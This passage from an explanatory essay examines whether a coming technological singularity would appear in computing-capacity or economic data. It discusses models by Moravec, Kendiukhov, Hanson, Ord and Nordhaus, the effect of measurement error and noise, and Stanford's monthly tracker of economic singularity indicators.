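Capacity exceeds the old trend by the same factor by which the growth rate exceeds its old value. On the 20-centimetre semi-log plot used earlier, where each doubling takes up a centimetre, the curve is less than a millimetre above the old trend line 8.7 years before the singularity, 2 millimetres above it at 5.8 years, and a centimetre above it at two years.

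Measurement error would make the change hard to detect early. If each measurement could be 20 percent too high or too low, someone comparing capacity with its level five or ten years earlier could not be sure that growth had sped up until about three years before the singularity. These times are longer when the original doubling time is longer. If capacity at first doubles every three years, growth is 5 percent above the original rate 13 years before the singularity and twice the original rate three years before it.

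If this model is right, a straight line on a logarithmic plot of computing power today is evidence against a singularity in the next few years. Very precise data could extend that period. If growth is less than 5 percent faster than the old pace of doubling every two years, the singularity must be more than 8.7 years away. But a straight line is almost no evidence about whether a singularity will happen later, because fifteen years before the singularity, growth in the model is only 0.6 percent faster than it would have been without help from computers.

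The line could also stay straight while computers take over the work. Moravec assumes that people keep up their pace, but improvements may be getting harder to find. If the human contribution fell by a fifth and computers made up the difference, the chart would show no change.

In another of Moravec's equations, growth slows before it speeds up. When both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total installed capacity follows tan²(t), and its relative growth rate is 4/sin(2t). That rate falls until computers do half the research, then rises. If capacity takes two years to double when growth is slowest, that low point comes nine years before the singularity. Growth is twice as fast six years before the low point and six years after it. Slower growth in installed capacity would therefore not prove that a singularity had become less likely, although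 this is only one of several equations Moravec tried.

### An upward bend as a warning sign

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and supposes that humans are 100 times ahead. While people do the engineering, AI grows exponentially and catches up in about ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, its growth rate becomes proportional to the square of its level, and the singularity follows 2.16 years later. Counting from 2019, this would be around 2031.

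Kendiukhov presents these figures as an illustration and regards the date as a lower bound. He suggests that an upward departure from the straight line on a logarithmic scale can signal that a singularity is approaching, and proposes a "barometer" to track it.

Computing capacity would give little warning of a singularity. In his model, the growth rate has doubled by about 13 months before the singularity, but capacity is then only 21 percent above the old trend line, which is within the error of many measurements. He allows that AI might speed up its own development before it matches people in general, in which case growth would start to accelerate earlier.

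Random shocks make the predicted surge harder to recognize. In one set of simulations, growth without shocks exploded after 25 periods. With shocks, it exploded anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods after the start, and in some runs it didn't explode within the 200 periods simulated. Large shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. Kendiukhov concludes that the record so far fits three explanations: people are still doing the engineering, AI already speeds up its own progress but only in proportion to the logarithm of its level, or growth is hyperbolic and very noisy. He considers the first most likely.

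He also says that nobody could mistake exponential growth for hyperbolic growth. That may be true of his simulations, but people could make that mistake with computing data. A barometer would have given a false alarm in the 1940s, when the arrival of electronic machines designed by people caused the biggest upward bend in Nordhaus's long record. Rising budgets can also bend a chart of total capacity, and so can a change in the machines or speed tests used to compile it.

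A bend in the trend is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence until someone finds the cause. Separating spending from computation per dollar would rule out one false alarm, a bend caused only by higher spending. Knowing how long each round of improvement takes would also help, since a singularity requires those times to shrink towards zero. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report these generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

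### Faster growth that stays finite

The economist Robin Hanson expects growth to jump to a much faster exponential. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of world output with three eras, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives doubling times of roughly 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. On a semi-log plot, this history appears as a series of straight lines joined by upward bends. An observer in the middle of a bend might fit a hyperbola and forecast a singularity, but growth would settle into a faster exponential instead.

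The last two transitions sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60. Hanson infers that the world economy might soon double in "a week to a month", but dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a longer range, about three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expects the economy to be doubling every year within three years of noticeably departing from its usual fluctuations. If it were as abrupt as the start of farming, there would be less warning. This is a loose guide because it rests on only two well-documented transitions, and Hanson himself says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

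In Hanson's account, computing power need not surge before a singularity. He expects existing trends to make hardware cheap enough for detailed copies of human brains within a few decades, though models of how brain cells work may take longer. Once such copies could do most mental work, the economy would grow faster, and the extra money and users would then make computers improve faster too. Hanson also argues that no improvement confined to one small part of the economy could start a new era. He points out that personal computers doubled in power per dollar every couple of years, but people using word processors and spreadsheets noticed little difference.

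Ord describes a similar path for AI capability in four phases:

- At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially.
- As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs.
- Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential.
- Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes two years, and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the rounds kept shortening without limit, capability would become infinite after 20 years. If no round can take less than three months, the shortening stops after 20 rounds, about 17 and a half years in, and capability then doubles every three months. By year 20 it has grown about 540-million-fold but is still finite. The two cases are identical for the first 17 and a half years, so nobody could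 tell from data from that period which one was under way.

This path includes a long surge, but the growth rate rises more slowly as AI approaches full automation. Later data would therefore fall below a hyperbola fitted to the early part. Ord adds that a change of speed alone could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without altering its course, each year would bring a decade's progress at the old rate, and a quantity that used to double every two years would double about every two and a half months. On a semi-log plot, its growth would still be a straight line, but ten times as steep.

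### A surge in software instead of hardware

Ord's curve shows what AI systems can do or how efficiently they do it, and computing hardware could follow a different curve. The software models described earlier assume that the amount of computation stays roughly fixed while efficiency surges, so they predict no surge in hardware before a singularity.

Suppose installed computing capacity doubles every two years, while software efficiency goes from doubling every year to doubling every month. Over the next twelve months, capacity grows by 41 percent as usual, efficiency grows 4,096-fold, and the work done grows about 5,800-fold. A chart of calculations per second or per dollar would show nothing unusual. Detecting the surge would require running new software on old machines and recording how much less computation it needed for the same task.

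Solomonoff and Moravec, by contrast, include faster hardware in the feedback loop, so their equations predict a visible bend in computing speed. The newer simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also includes research outside software, and it reaches a singularity within six years. Any surge in hardware would have to come during those six years, when software research no longer depends on people.

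Because new hardware takes much longer to produce than new software, a surge in hardware driven by AI research would probably follow a surge in software. Installed capacity could still rise first if companies spent heavily in anticipation, as they have been doing, but that rise would reflect investors' expectations rather than the strength of the feedback loop.

### What Nordhaus looked for in the economy

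Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics, counting growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. In his theory, the outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace labour and other inputs with computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that computing can't replace become a bottleneck, and cheaper computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of production, and growth speeds up.

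In the late stage of that second case, output Y is almost proportional to capital K, and its growth rate is

h + sY/K

where h is the rate at which technology improves and s is the share of output that people invest. Output per unit of capital rises as e^(ht), so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This is double exponential growth, so Nordhaus's singularity has no vertical asymptote.

In his example, technology improves by a steady 10 percent a year, the number of workers is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth in output goes off the top of his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Computation per dollar would follow a straight line on a semi-log plot throughout. Total installed capacity would bend upwards because people buy more computers when the economy grows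 faster, but this would happen alongside the economy's acceleration rather than before it.

Nordhaus derived six signs from this theory and checked them against US data.

| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | close to 1 | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
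| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | slow fall since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | up, mainly through software and other intellectual property | positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | no broad rise | negative |

In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the pace since 2000, the United States would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get that high. These dates assume that the shares keep rising linearly, so they would be far too late if the trends sped up.

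Nordhaus warns that faster productivity growth could have causes other than computing. An upward bend in a chart of computing capacity could also have more than one cause. His productivity test may also miss an acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity normally rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, its percentage growth normally falls over time. A steady percentage would then mean that progress was speeding up, but Nordhaus's test would show no change.

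Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's exercise every month with twelve indicators. It keeps three of his six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab dropped two tests because the data are hard to maintain. It dropped the third, the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio might fall during a growth explosion. Nordhaus's equations support this choice, since output per unit of capital eventually rises exponentially in them unless capital is adjusted for its improving quality.

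The lab rated seven indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence, and found no decisive sign of one. Output, productivity and total energy use were neutral. Electricity generation had grown slightly faster than usual, which the lab counted as mild evidence.

The two indicators rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have been rising for a long time. The lab compares recent data with what it would expect if each indicator's trend had flattened in 2010, so an indicator can be rated strong just by continuing to rise at its old pace. Even if all the trends had flattened, about two or three of the twelve indicators would get at least a mild rating by chance.
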